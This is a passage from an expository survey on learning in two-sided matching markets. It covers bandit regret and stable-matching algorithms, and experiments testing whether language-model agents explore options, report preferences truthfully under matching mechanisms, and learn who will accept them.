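|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy, at a price of 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Percy, at a price of 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Quinn, at a price of 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, the client has the right partner but pays too much. The client and Quinn could leave and share a surplus of 2, so the platform would have to pay the client 2 to stay. In the third row, the client and Percy could get 4 together but currently get only 1, so the platform would have to pay them a subsidy of 3 to keep them.

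Regret is the sum of these subsidies over all rounds. To keep it low, in each round the platform computes a stable matching and its prices as if every upper confidence bound were the true value. The resulting instability is at most the total width of the matched pairs' confidence intervals, provided the intervals contain the true values. Optimistic estimates can only overstate what a group could gain by leaving, so if a group has no reason to leave under those estimates, only errors in the values of its current matches can cause instability, and the platform is about to sample those values.

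How quickly this works depends on how much one match reveals about others. The table is for 1,000 participants, all present in every round, and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. N is the total number of participants, and n is the largest number present in any round.

| Structure of values | Order of total instability | Rounds until average instability per participant is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
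| No structure | N√(nT) | 100,000 |
| Values depend on d = 10 known features of the partner | d√(NnT) | 10,000 |
| Values depend only on which of c = 10 types each partner belongs to | c√(nT) | 10 |

When values have no structure and everyone is present in each round, no algorithm can do much better, because the platform has to learn about every pair separately. When participants have types, each match provides data about all similar pairs.

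Jagadeesan and colleagues also proved a bound on the order of N⁵ log(NT) / Δ², where Δ is the difference in total value between the best matching and the second-best. The bound requires the platform to choose prices well inside the stable range. If Percy's price were 7, the slightest overestimate could push it too high and make a correct matching unstable.

This gap can be much larger than any one participant's. In the earlier market, p1 prefers a1 by only 0.01 and p2 prefers a2 by 1. If both arms prefer p1 by the same amount, the two possible matchings differ in total value by 1.01, which makes the 1/Δ² factor about 10,000 times smaller than with p1's gap of 0.01. Player p2 gains enough from a2 to outweigh whatever p1 loses by not matching with a2, so p1's exact preference hardly matters.

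A platform can recover what it spends on learning if leaving is costly. Suppose finding another partner costs each participant ε. The platform can then charge up to ε per participant in each round without driving anyone away. With 100 participants and ε = 0.1, the platform would first make a profit after around 92,000 rounds, according to Jagadeesan and colleagues' formula with constant factors ignored. The profit comes from participants' difficulty in leaving, so it could continue long after the platform has stopped learning.

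The model assumes that the platform receives honest but noisy feedback from both partners after every match. For markets where payments are impossible, Jagadeesan and colleagues define a similar subsidy and show that the existing UCB platform keeps this subsidy on the order of N^(3/2)√T. But without payments, the subsidy no longer equals what an unhappy group could gain by leaving.

*Learn to Match with No Regret* (2022) later extended the measure to reinforcement learning in markets whose state changes over time. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis extended it to games and dropped the assumption that being unmatched is always worth zero.

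### Choosing among stable matchings

Without payments, a platform can still choose which stable matching to aim for. Hosseini and Zhang compare two goals when both sides are learning. The *utilitarian* goal is the highest total value, and the *Rawlsian* or *maximin* goal is the highest value for whoever is worst off. In one of their examples, with four players and four arms, there are four stable matchings:

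| Stable matching | Each player gets | Each arm gets | Total | Worst-off gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for players | 3.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Maximin | 2.5 | 1.7 or 1.8 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Utilitarian | 1.5 | 3.0 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Best for arms | 0.5 | 3.5 | 16 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian matching maximises total welfare, while the maximin matching maximises the welfare of the worst-off participant. Compared with the utilitarian matching, the maximin matching gives the worst-off participant 0.2 more but lowers total welfare by 1. Both are far better for the worst-off participant than deferred acceptance, whichever side proposes. The worst-off participants are the players under the utilitarian matching, but two of the arms under the maximin matching.

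A platform can find the stable matching with the highest total welfare without listing every stable matching, which could take exponentially long in a large market. It can start with the stable matching that is best for the players and look for *rotations*, in which a group of players exchange arms in a cycle and the matching stays stable. This example has three rotations, and each moves every player down one place in its ranking. They change the total by +1, +1 and −2, so the platform should stop after the second. For larger markets, Hosseini and Zhang use an existing method that finds the best set of rotations efficiently.

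These goals make learning harder because correct rankings are no longer enough. Suppose the platform in the two-player market that opened this section has every ranking right, but overestimates the players' values for their favourite arms, at 1.82 and 1.79, and slightly underestimates the others. It will then estimate totals of 4.61 and 3.8 for the two stable matchings and choose the first, whose true total is 3.3.

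In the four-player market, estimates within 0.25 of the truth guarantee correct rankings. Hosseini and Zhang's conditions require errors below 0.0625 for the utilitarian goal and 0.05 for the maximin goal, which take about 16 and 25 times as many samples, respectively. Their maximin condition also seems to miss a case, because it compares values only within each side of the market, but the worst-off participant may be a player in one matching and an arm in another.

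Their algorithm explores and commits in doubling phases, as Basu and colleagues' did. With N participants on each side and T large enough, regret is on the order of N² log T log log T for the utilitarian goal and N log T log log T for the maximin goal. Utilitarian regret adds up everyone's losses, while maximin regret counts only the shortfall of the worst-off, so the smaller bound doesn't mean the maximin goal is easier.

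The guarantee requires T to be impractically large. The lower bound on T is three nested exponentials of 1/β², where β is the accuracy required. Even for β = 0.5, far looser than in the example, T would have more than 10²³ digits. The simulations are more informative. In 200 random markets of each size, with 5, 10 or 15 participants per side, regret under both goals approached zero as exploration increased, and larger markets needed more samples.

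*Fair Stable Matching* (2026) describes a market where the stable matching with the best total of ranks does poorly for the worst-off player, and the one that is best for the worst-off player has a poor total. As another compromise, it proposes using Nash social welfare, the product of everyone's values. In the four-player market, that product is about 410 for the utilitarian matching and 366 for the maximin one, so it would favour the utilitarian matching.

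Payments would do better than any of these. If each arm in the utilitarian matching paid its player 0.75, all eight participants would get 2.25. The total would still be 18, and no player and arm could both gain by leaving their partners for each other, because no pair's combined value exceeds 4.5. Payments work for freelancers and clients, who already exchange money, but colleges don't usually sell places, and few people would accept payment to date someone they dislike.

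## Whether AI agents explore their options

The learners described so far mostly follow rules that make them explore. A language model has no such rule unless someone gives it one. It picks an option based on a prompt that describes the task and past results, and it may not return to options it has rarely tried. Researchers have tested whether models explore mostly with ordinary bandit problems, where the model has to learn what each option is worth but no option can refuse. These tests are therefore little evidence of how models learn who will accept them.

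### Early failures

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. In their main test, a model chose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and the others 40%. The researchers varied the prompt, sometimes adding a hint to explore, a summary of past results or a request to reason step by step.

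With only 10 or 20 runs per set-up, rewards were too noisy to compare, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the model never chose the best button again after a certain round. In a longer test of 500 rounds, GPT-4 with the plainest prompt failed this way in more than 60% of 20 runs. In some other set-ups, the model instead kept choosing all the buttons about equally often.

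The only set-up that explored well used GPT-4 with the hint, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of how often the model had tried each button and the average reward from each. The same set-up failed without the summary, so part of the difficulty was working out the averages from a long list of results.

Newer models have largely overcome that difficulty in simple cases. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a full history of results for five options and asked which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, while GPT-5-mini got every answer right. But an agent in a market has to collect this data itself.

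### Settling too early

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B choose between two peers when repeatedly delegating arithmetic questions. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each peer and how well that peer had done. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and keep using it, even though it was sometimes the worse one.

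Choosing the worse peer doesn't by itself show poor exploration, because 50 rounds are too few to tell these peers apart reliably. Even if a model asked each peer 25 questions, the worse one would have the better record about 20% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the models quickly stopped trying both peers, while UCB, on the same task, kept sampling both and usually ended up favouring the better one.

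*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found similar rigidity in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models chose between two options over 100 rounds, with 200 runs for each condition. When both options paid out 25% of the time and the models ran with little randomness, they chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. They almost always started with the option called X, and often stayed with it after an early win.

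This rigidity did not reduce the models' rewards when the options were equally good. It reduced them only a little in the other condition, where X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, because the models' habit of starting with X led them to the better option. The experiment therefore does not show how they would have done if Y had been better. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out any reasoning first.

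Making a model's output more random does not replace exploration. At the highest randomness setting, Gemini-2.5's average wins in the unequal condition fell from 74 to 50, the number expected from choosing by coin toss.

### When names steer the search

Options in a real market have names and descriptions, which a language model takes into account, unlike a bandit algorithm. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how these affected three models' choices among three options worth 75, 50 and 25 on average. In the runs shown below, the task was to recommend clothing, with ten runs per condition. Rewards had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to identify the best. A score of 0 means always choosing the best option, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

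| Learner | Random letters and digits as names | Names that rank the options correctly | The same names, best and worst swapped | Names that mislead through everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the options had meaningless names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB. Qwen and OLMo beat UCB when the names were accurate, because they chose the best option immediately. They also followed the names when these were swapped, which led them to the worst option, and they rarely tried another. The false ranking had little effect on Gemini, but names that conflicted with everyday knowledge still misled it.

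A warning that names might mislead increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it much more. All three models also tended to explore more when rewards were negative, even when the differences between options stayed the same. For Gemini, this effect was mostly limited to the clothing task with everyday-knowledge names.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.2, which Harris and Slivkins used in some of their harder tests, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Stronger models have come out since, and they may explore better. But the differences among the models above show that a model that explores well with neutral names may not do so with suggestive ones.

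### Training a model to explore

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why Gemma 2 models of three sizes settle on an option too early. With ten options and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 6.5 options on average, and they rarely tried a new one after the first ten rounds. With 20 options, the largest model tried 45% of them.

The problem wasn't simply that the model didn't know what to do. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right option in 87% of its calculations. Yet even after a correct calculation, it usually chose the best option it had already tried instead of the one its own scores favoured. (The paper puts the share of such choices at 58% in one place and 64% in another.)

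The researchers then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that led to good choices. Both models' regret fell. The share of options the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, though it still explored too little. Adding a bonus during training for each new option it tried worked better, raising that share from about 50% to 70%.

Training can also lower regret without making a model explore reliably. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-option problems lasting 50 rounds. Some models learned from examples of UCB's choices and others from rewards. Their average regret became comparable to UCB's, even in problems six times as long. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best option early and never return to it. Some models rewarded for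 copying UCB had lower regret than UCB itself because they explored less.

A short training run can favour agents that commit early. Suppose an agent commits after a brief trial and has a 5% chance of choosing an option worth 0.2 less per round than the best. Its expected loss is 0.5 over 50 rounds and 50 over 5,000. If exploring more would prevent the mistake but lose 2 in reward along the way, it would be worth doing over 5,000 rounds but not over 50. The agent that commits early would therefore have lower average regret over 50 rounds.

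### Suggesting options and choosing among them

Language models are more useful for suggesting which options to try. Harris and Slivkins gave two older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5, a list of 1,682 films and asked for ten worth considering. The UCB algorithm then learned which of the ten a particular user liked best over 1,000 rounds. The average reward, out of a possible 1,000, was 735 with Mistral's suggestions, 672 with Qwen's and 570 with ten random films. Telling the models to ignore popularity made no significant difference.

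The same study found that newer models still had trouble choosing when an option's value depended on circumstances. In one puzzle, the model had to use a description of a room's contents and a history of numerical rewards to pick the best action. GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression, which got about 70% of the answers right even though the true relationship wasn't linear. An agent hiring freelancers faces a similar problem, since the best freelancer for one job may be wrong for the next.

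These results suggest that the model could use its general knowledge to draw up a shortlist, while a conventional statistical algorithm tracks results and selects what to try next. However, misleading names or descriptions could cause the model to leave a good option off the shortlist, and later exploration would then not find it.

### Searching in Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used it to study how agents search. In the larger version, 100 customer agents deal with 300 agents representing Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for the one it chooses.

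Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase is worth nothing unless the restaurant provides all of them. If the items normally cost $20, a purchase that provides everything is worth $40. A customer who pays $16 for it gains $24, but one who pays $16 at a restaurant that lacks an extra loses the whole $16.

When the search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches. Bansal and colleagues then varied the *consideration set*, the number of search results an agent received, from 3 to 100. More results made customers worse off. In the restaurant market, their total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more.

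Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Contacting more helps only if the agent then compares their offers. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted every business it saw, but its customers did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more businesses brings in more poor proposals, and that the agent accepts some of them because they arrive early.

They tested that comparison by recording which proposal agents accepted. Every model strongly favoured the first to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. When three identical businesses appeared in search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose each position about equally often, so the bias wasn't a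 general preference for whatever came first.

Bansal and colleagues describe the result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. This slightly overstates what the experiment shows, because they don't report in the main text whether the competing proposals differed in quality. If all the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. The experiment does show that most agents would often miss a better offer that arrived later.

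### Why the first acceptable offer is too soon

An agent that takes the first acceptable offer under-explores, because it stops before learning what else is available. Suppose each acceptable offer gains the customer between $0 and $20, with every amount equally likely. The first offer is worth $10 on average, and the best of three is worth $15. If the agent has a $10 offer, the next one has a 50% chance of being better, by $5 on average, so seeing it is worth $2.50. If the first offer will stay open, the agent should wait unless waiting costs more than that. If the agent has an $18 offer, seeing the next one is worth only 10 cents, so accepting immediately is usually sensible.

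An agent that pays for the first proposal it receives gives up the main advantage of deferred acceptance. This makes the market more like Das and Kamenica's sequential offers, which rarely led to stable outcomes, except that the agents in Magentic Marketplace could have waited for other proposals.

Taking the first offer also changes sellers' incentives. Suppose a fast restaurant replies first 80% of the time with an offer that gains the customer $8, while a slower one offers a gain of $14. If agents always take the first offer, the fast restaurant gets 80% of the sales and customers gain $9.20 on average instead of $14. The slower restaurant could get more sales by replying faster, but not by cutting its price or improving its food.

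The agents in Magentic Marketplace didn't learn from one purchase to the next. If they did, but kept taking the first offer, they would learn mostly about fast sellers and little about slower ones, even after many more purchases.

### Where exploration could sit

An agent's exploration could come from the language model's own choices, from a coded learner attached to the model, or from a provider that pools experience across users. Most of the evidence above concerns the model's own choices. These are the most flexible, because a model can consider a job description or a user's remark, but also the hardest to predict.

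A coded learner can be very simple. When Schmied and colleagues made the largest Gemma model try every option once before choosing freely, its regret came close to UCB's. Choi and colleagues built a more elaborate version for agents that consult each other on questions. Their code chooses which peer to consult by scoring each one on features such as its past success and how much its last answer differs from the agent's own, then adding a bonus for uncertainty. The language model still answers the questions. This improved both exploration and the agents' answers. Agents given the same information and told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that chose peers at random.

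In that system, peers always respond when an agent consults them. A coded learner for a two-sided market would also have to track whether potential partners accept, separately from how valuable each match is. It would need a measure of how well each match turned out, and users may not bother to give one.

Even a good learner can learn little from one user's data. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.5, UCB allowed 221 tries of a worse option. A user who hires ten freelancers a year would need 22 years to try one freelancer that many times. A provider with 1,000 such users would see 10,000 hires a year.

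Pooling data works best when users want similar things. If their tastes differ, the provider has to learn how value depends on the user and the job, as in the contextual markets described earlier. Data on acceptance is even harder to pool, because a freelancer who accepts most clients may refuse one who pays late. And if every agent uses the same data and recommends the same freelancer, their users may all end up competing for that person. A provider can spread out its own users, but it can't coordinate with agents from other providers.

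### When competition favours greed

A provider that pools experience must also be willing to explore, which means giving some users a worse match now so that others get better ones later. In *Competing Bandits*, Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) used simulations to study whether firms competing for users would explore. The simulations build on a theoretical model from an earlier paper of the same name (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017).

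Two firms face the same ten options and don't know how good each one is. Users arrive one at a time and choose the firm with the better reputation, which is its average reward over its last 100 users. The firm then picks an option for that user and learns from the result. It can't see the other firm's results. Each firm wants as many users as possible and commits in advance to one algorithm for picking options.

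In one set of contests, one firm used a greedy algorithm, which always chose the option that looked best, and the other used Thompson sampling, which explores. Before competing, each firm served a fixed number of users to gather data and build a reputation. The table shows the Thompson sampling firm's share of the next 2,000 users, averaged over 1,000 simulated problems of each kind.

| How good the options are | After 20 users each | After 250 users each | After 500 users each |
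|---|---|---|---|
| One succeeds 70% of the time, the rest 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| Success rates spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| Many very good or very bad options | 31% | 72% | 75% |

Exploration hurt a firm most when it meant trying some very bad options. The firm's early results were worse, so it lost users and the data it needed to improve. In at least half the runs that produced the 31% figure, every user chose the same firm from beginning to end. When there were no very bad options, exploration did less harm, and the exploring firm won most users even after a short starting period.

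Firms had more reason to explore when they had some users they couldn't easily lose. If one firm entered the market 200 users before its rival, Thompson sampling was its best choice in all three kinds of problem. In the kind with many extremes, a greedy latecomer got 12% of the users against an early firm using Thompson sampling, and 30% against a greedy one. Having 10% of users choose a firm at random also protected exploration. Over 10,000 users, this raised the explorer's share against the greedy firm from 30% to 76% in the same kind of problem.

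Aridor and colleagues had in mind services such as search engines and recommendation sites, so applying their results to providers of AI agents is an inference. If users switch agents after a few disappointing purchases, a new provider may do best to stick with sellers it already knows. A provider whose agent comes with a phone or office software has more freedom to explore, because its users are less likely to leave over one poor match. That provider would also collect better data, making it harder for a newcomer to catch up.

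Unlike the firms in the model, which compete only on the quality of their choices, AI agents also differ in price and in what else they can do. Many users may therefore choose an agent for reasons unrelated to how well it picks freelancers or restaurants. Providers would then lose fewer users when their agents explore, but they would also gain fewer by finding better matches. Users may not notice a missed match, since if an agent accepts the first decent offer, its user never sees the better one that would have come next.

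## AI agents in simulated matching markets

Two experiments from 2026 put language models into markets where both sides have to agree to a match, unlike most of the tests above, where the agent's options couldn't refuse it. In one, the agents knew everyone's preferences and either negotiated freely or submitted rankings to a central procedure. In the other, the agents learned by proposing who would accept them.

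### Negotiating freely or submitting a ranking

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, set up markets with five proposers and five receivers. In the prompts, these were job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. Either GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, or Gemini 2.5 Flash played all the agents in a market. The researchers tested each way of running the market on all 30 combinations of five sets of preferences, three settings and two models, with 100 runs per combination.

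Free negotiation lasted up to 30 rounds. In each round, a proposer sent a receiver one message, which could be ordinary conversation or a formal application, and the receiver replied. Proposers were paired with receivers at random in the *passive* version and chose whom to message in the *active* version. Under the centralised procedures, each proposer submitted one ranking, and a computer worked out the matching from the submitted rankings and the receivers' true rankings.

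Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every combination. Passive negotiation never exceeded 60%. Active negotiation mostly stayed below 70%, although it reached 99% or 100% in three combinations.

The results for efficiency were similar. Hoshino and colleagues call a matching efficient if no other matching would make one proposer better off without making another worse off. A procedure in which proposers choose one at a time in random order produced an efficient matching in at least 99% of trials. Passive negotiation produced one in at most 46%, and active negotiation again mostly stayed below 70%.

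Negotiation did worse partly because acceptances were final. In one of the markets, four job seekers want company D most, and a fifth, s2, wants company E. If everyone applies to their favourite, D takes s4 and E takes s2. D has rejected s5, whose next choice is E, and E prefers s5 to s2. Under deferred acceptance E would switch, but in the negotiation it has already committed to s2, so s5 and E become a blocking pair. E could have turned s2 down and waited, but only if it had worked out in advance that D would reject s5.

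In two of the five markets, deferred acceptance never replaces anyone. The three combinations where active negotiation was almost always stable all came from these two markets.

Even in these combinations, proposers could do badly. In one of them, with GPT-5.2 playing both students and schools, all 100 trials ended in a stable matching but only 88 were efficient for the students. This market has just two stable matchings, one that gives students s2 and s5 their first choices and another that gives s2 its second choice and s5 its last. So the other 12 trials must have ended in the students' worst stable matching, although every agent had enough information to find the better one.

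The comparison somewhat favours the centralised procedures. They needed one decision from each of five agents, while negotiation needed several decisions from ten, which left more room for mistakes. Passive negotiation was also at a disadvantage because a proposer met any particular receiver only once every five rounds on average. Every trial started afresh with known preferences, so the experiment tests how agents negotiate and report, not how they learn.

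### When honesty did not follow the theory

A procedure is *strategy-proof* for proposers if they can never do better by misreporting their rankings. Hoshino and colleagues expected agents to be more honest under strategy-proof procedures. The table gives the share of proposers that submitted their true rankings. The figures for deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version come from the two markets that can be compared with an earlier experiment on people.

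| Procedure | How it works | Strategy-proof | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | As described earlier | Yes | 95% (people: about 55%) |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) | Cancels applications that displaced a rival but later failed, then runs again | No | 87% (people: about 70%) |
| Boston | Like deferred acceptance, but every acceptance is final | No | Far fewer than under the others |
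| Random serial dictatorship | Proposers choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% (people: 40–60%) |
| Top trading cycles | Proposers trade the priority they have with different receivers | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini |

Top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, is the exception. Gemini generally reported its preferences more truthfully under EADA, even though EADA isn't strategy-proof, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite.

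Some dishonest rankings were sensible. In one market under the Boston procedure, if s5 ranks honestly, it applies to company C and loses to s4, and by then only its last choice still has room. If it ranks its fourth choice first instead, it gets that company and pushes s3 from first choice to last. Hoshino and colleagues found that s5 often misreported in this market and usually did at least as well as if everyone had been honest. Under EADA, however, misreporting often made the agent worse off.

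The agents sometimes misreported their preferences when this was to their advantage, but they also did so when it couldn't help them. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the more complicated procedures or tried too hard to be strategic. The job market and the school market differed only in the names used, but efficient outcomes were about 7 percentage points less common in the job market, and honest reporting was about 4 points less common.

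The prompt printed in the paper for deferred acceptance also contains EADA's extra steps. This is probably an editing mistake, since agents' honesty differed significantly between the two conditions. If agents saw the same instructions in both, that difference would be hard to interpret.

A separate experiment supports the idea that agents need to recognise that honesty is safe. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older models play students in deferred acceptance with four students and four schools. All four models misreported, putting an average of 4.2% of the pairs of schools in a ranking in the wrong order, or about one pair for every four rankings. Telling the models that a rejection only sends the application to the next choice reduced this to 0.2%. Asking them to plan through the rounds or think about their opponents made their rankings worse overall. More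 capable models were already nearly truthful, so better instructions could improve their rankings very little.

Even a few dishonest agents can affect many matchings. If agents erred independently, five agents who were each honest 95% of the time would all be honest in 77% of trials, and five who were each honest 87% of the time would all be honest in 50%. Many of these errors did not affect stability under deferred acceptance. Top trading cycles did worse, and in some of the job-market combinations fewer than half the trials were efficient.

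### Learning who will accept

Fan and colleagues studied a market where agents don't know who will accept them. They simulated 50 men and 50 women looking for a spouse, with ages, incomes and other traits based on Chinese survey data. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored how desirable each person would find each potential partner. A separate statistical learner for each person estimated which potential partners would accept them.

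The simulation runs for up to 500 periods, and each person still in the market gets one turn per period on average. On a turn, a person meets up to 25 randomly chosen candidates and considers only those they like better than their current partner. They propose to one and, if refused, may try others, up to a limit. A candidate accepts if the proposer is better than the candidate's own partner, and any abandoned partners return to the market. At the end of each period, every couple has a 5% chance of becoming permanent and leaving the market.

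Person i chooses whom to ask by calculating an index for each candidate j:

$$I_{ij} = \Delta U_{ij}\;\sigma\!\left(\hat\theta_i\cdot x_{ij}+\beta s_{ij}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The first factor, ΔU, is how much better the candidate would be for person i than i's current partner, or than the minimum i would accept if single. The second is an optimistic estimate of the probability that the candidate accepts. The list xᵢⱼ compares the two people's age, income, education, family background, housing and appearance, and the weights θ̂ᵢ come from i's past proposals. The margin s is larger when i has rarely asked similar people, and β, set to 1 in the main experiment, controls how much the margin counts. The function σ converts the total into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 50%.

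Suppose a man is choosing between two women, Ana and Bea:

| Candidate | Gain ΔU | Estimated score | Margin | Optimistic chance of a yes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.30 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 31% | 0.093 |
| Bea | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 67% | 0.100 |

He asks Bea because her higher chance of accepting slightly outweighs Ana's greater appeal. If he had hardly ever asked anyone like Ana, Ana's margin might be 1.0. Ana's optimistic chance would then be 50% and her index 0.150, so he would ask her first.

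This resembles Das and Kamenica's rule of multiplying value by acceptance probability, with two changes. The margin makes people test their pessimistic estimates instead of giving up after a few refusals. The learner also works from traits, so one woman's refusal changes his estimates for similar women. He needs less data this way, but he can be misled because he can't see whether she refused only because she already had a better partner.

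Fan and colleagues proved that, for a version of the rule with carefully chosen margins, the average loss per proposal from not knowing the acceptance probabilities shrinks to zero if the model's errors become small enough on average. There is no guarantee that the errors will become that small, because they depend on relationships the proposer can't observe.

### How much did acceptance learning add?

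Fan and colleagues compared this rule with five other methods, averaging over 50 runs. Welfare is the average score, out of 100, that partners give each other. The rank gap is the difference between how highly men and women, on average, rank their final partners.

| Method | Preferences known at the start | Welfare | Rank gap | Blocking pairs | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | All | 54.87 | 2.74 | 0 | 873 |
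| DeepSeek writes the whole matching | All | 54.63 | 2.57 | 9.40 | n/a |
| Axtell and Kimbrough's search model | Each person's own ranking | 54.73 | 2.43 | 19.90 | 31,505 |
| Ask a random preferred candidate | None | 55.24 | 1.54 | 38.00 | 13,782 |
| Ask the most desirable candidate | None | 55.92 | 1.84 | 17.58 | 16,753 |
| Ask the candidate with the highest index | None | 56.01 | 2.11 | 16.28 | 16,592 |

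The full rule had the highest welfare, 1.14 points above deferred acceptance. Asking the most desirable candidate, without predicting the answer, gained 1.05 of those points, and acceptance learning added the other 0.09.

The welfare difference is too small to separate from chance. Welfare varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for one rule and 0.6 for the other, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.11 if the runs are independent. The differences in blocking pairs and proposals are also well within chance variation. The two rules differ most clearly in the rank gap, where acceptance learning did worse.

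A likely explanation is that refusals do almost no harm in this simulation. Proposing carries no penalty, and a person who is refused can ask someone else in the same turn. Suppose the man above has a 27% chance with Ana and a 62% chance with Bea. If he can ask only one of them, Bea is the better choice, with an expected gain of 0.093 against 0.081. If he can ask the other after a refusal, his expected gain is 0.149 if he starts with Ana and 0.124 if he starts with Bea. It is then better to ask the most desirable candidate first, as in deferred acceptance. Fan and colleagues note that their index maximises the expected gain from a single proposal and may not give the best order for several.

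Acceptance learning should matter more when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, as when a freelancer spends an afternoon on a bid, but this experiment can't show how much more.

The advantage over deferred acceptance is also hard to interpret, because the welfare figure averages over couples and ignores anyone left single. If 50 couples average 55 and one couple scoring 30 is no longer matched, the average rises to 55.5, even though two more people are single. Fan and colleagues describe the share of people matched as high, but a small difference in that share between the two methods could account for part of the 1.14-point advantage.

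Higher welfare didn't bring stability either. The full rule left about 16 blocking pairs on average, and since permanent couples leave the market, those pairs may never form. The number of blocking pairs depended more on how quickly couples became permanent than on how much people explored. Very fast commitment locked people into poor matches, and very slow commitment left too much unsettled.

Trading up can also reduce welfare while a market is running. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a man and a woman leave their partners for each other and each gain 0.05. Their former partners each lose a match they valued at 0.99, a loss the new couple did not take into account.

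### A head start that brought no advantage

Fan and colleagues tested whether a person does better by starting with knowledge of who will accept. They gave one man at a time the weights learned in earlier runs, while everyone else started from scratch, and did this for each of the 50 men over ten new runs.

Eleven men ended up with partners they ranked higher, 13 with partners they ranked lower, and 26 saw no change. The average effect was slightly negative. Twenty-two men made fewer proposals and 25 made more.

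Giving all the men a head start made little difference either. Welfare was 55.71, compared with 55.84 without it. Proposals fell by about 4% and blocking pairs fell from 16.7 to 15.8, both small relative to the variation between runs. Fan and colleagues point out that a woman can still refuse a man who knows her likely answer, and that men with the same information may compete for the same women.

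The advantage may also have been brief, because the algorithm as written has each man refit his weights after every proposal using only his own history in the current market. The inherited weights might therefore have affected little beyond his first choice. The test is better evidence that a good starting guess doesn't help much than that lasting knowledge is useless.

The simulation also models people, and only loosely represents AI agents acting for them. DeepSeek supplied the preferences from prompts that told it, for example, to have men care most about appearance and women about housing and income. A formula determined every proposal, and the receiver accepted exactly when the proposer scored above both the receiver's minimum standard and any current partner. No agent had a user whose wishes it might misunderstand, and none learned from being in a relationship that its partner was better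 or worse than expected.

### Bidding for jobs over repeated rounds

Other experiments have let language models make the competitive decisions themselves. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) had agents repeatedly compete for a limited shared resource, and found that they coordinated no better than people or simple rules. Unlike that resource, both sides of a matching market have preferences, so an agent has to be wanted by the other side as well as avoid crowds.

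Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) simulated a freelance market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. Eight language-model agents and two agents following fixed rules competed for 16 jobs per round over 100 rounds. In each round, an agent either trained to improve its skills or submitted a ranked list of jobs with a price for each. A platform scored the bids for each job by reputation and price, adding some randomness to represent clients' individual tastes, then ran deferred acceptance with jobs proposing. Agents could see who won each job and how reputations changed, but not their rivals' prices or true skills.

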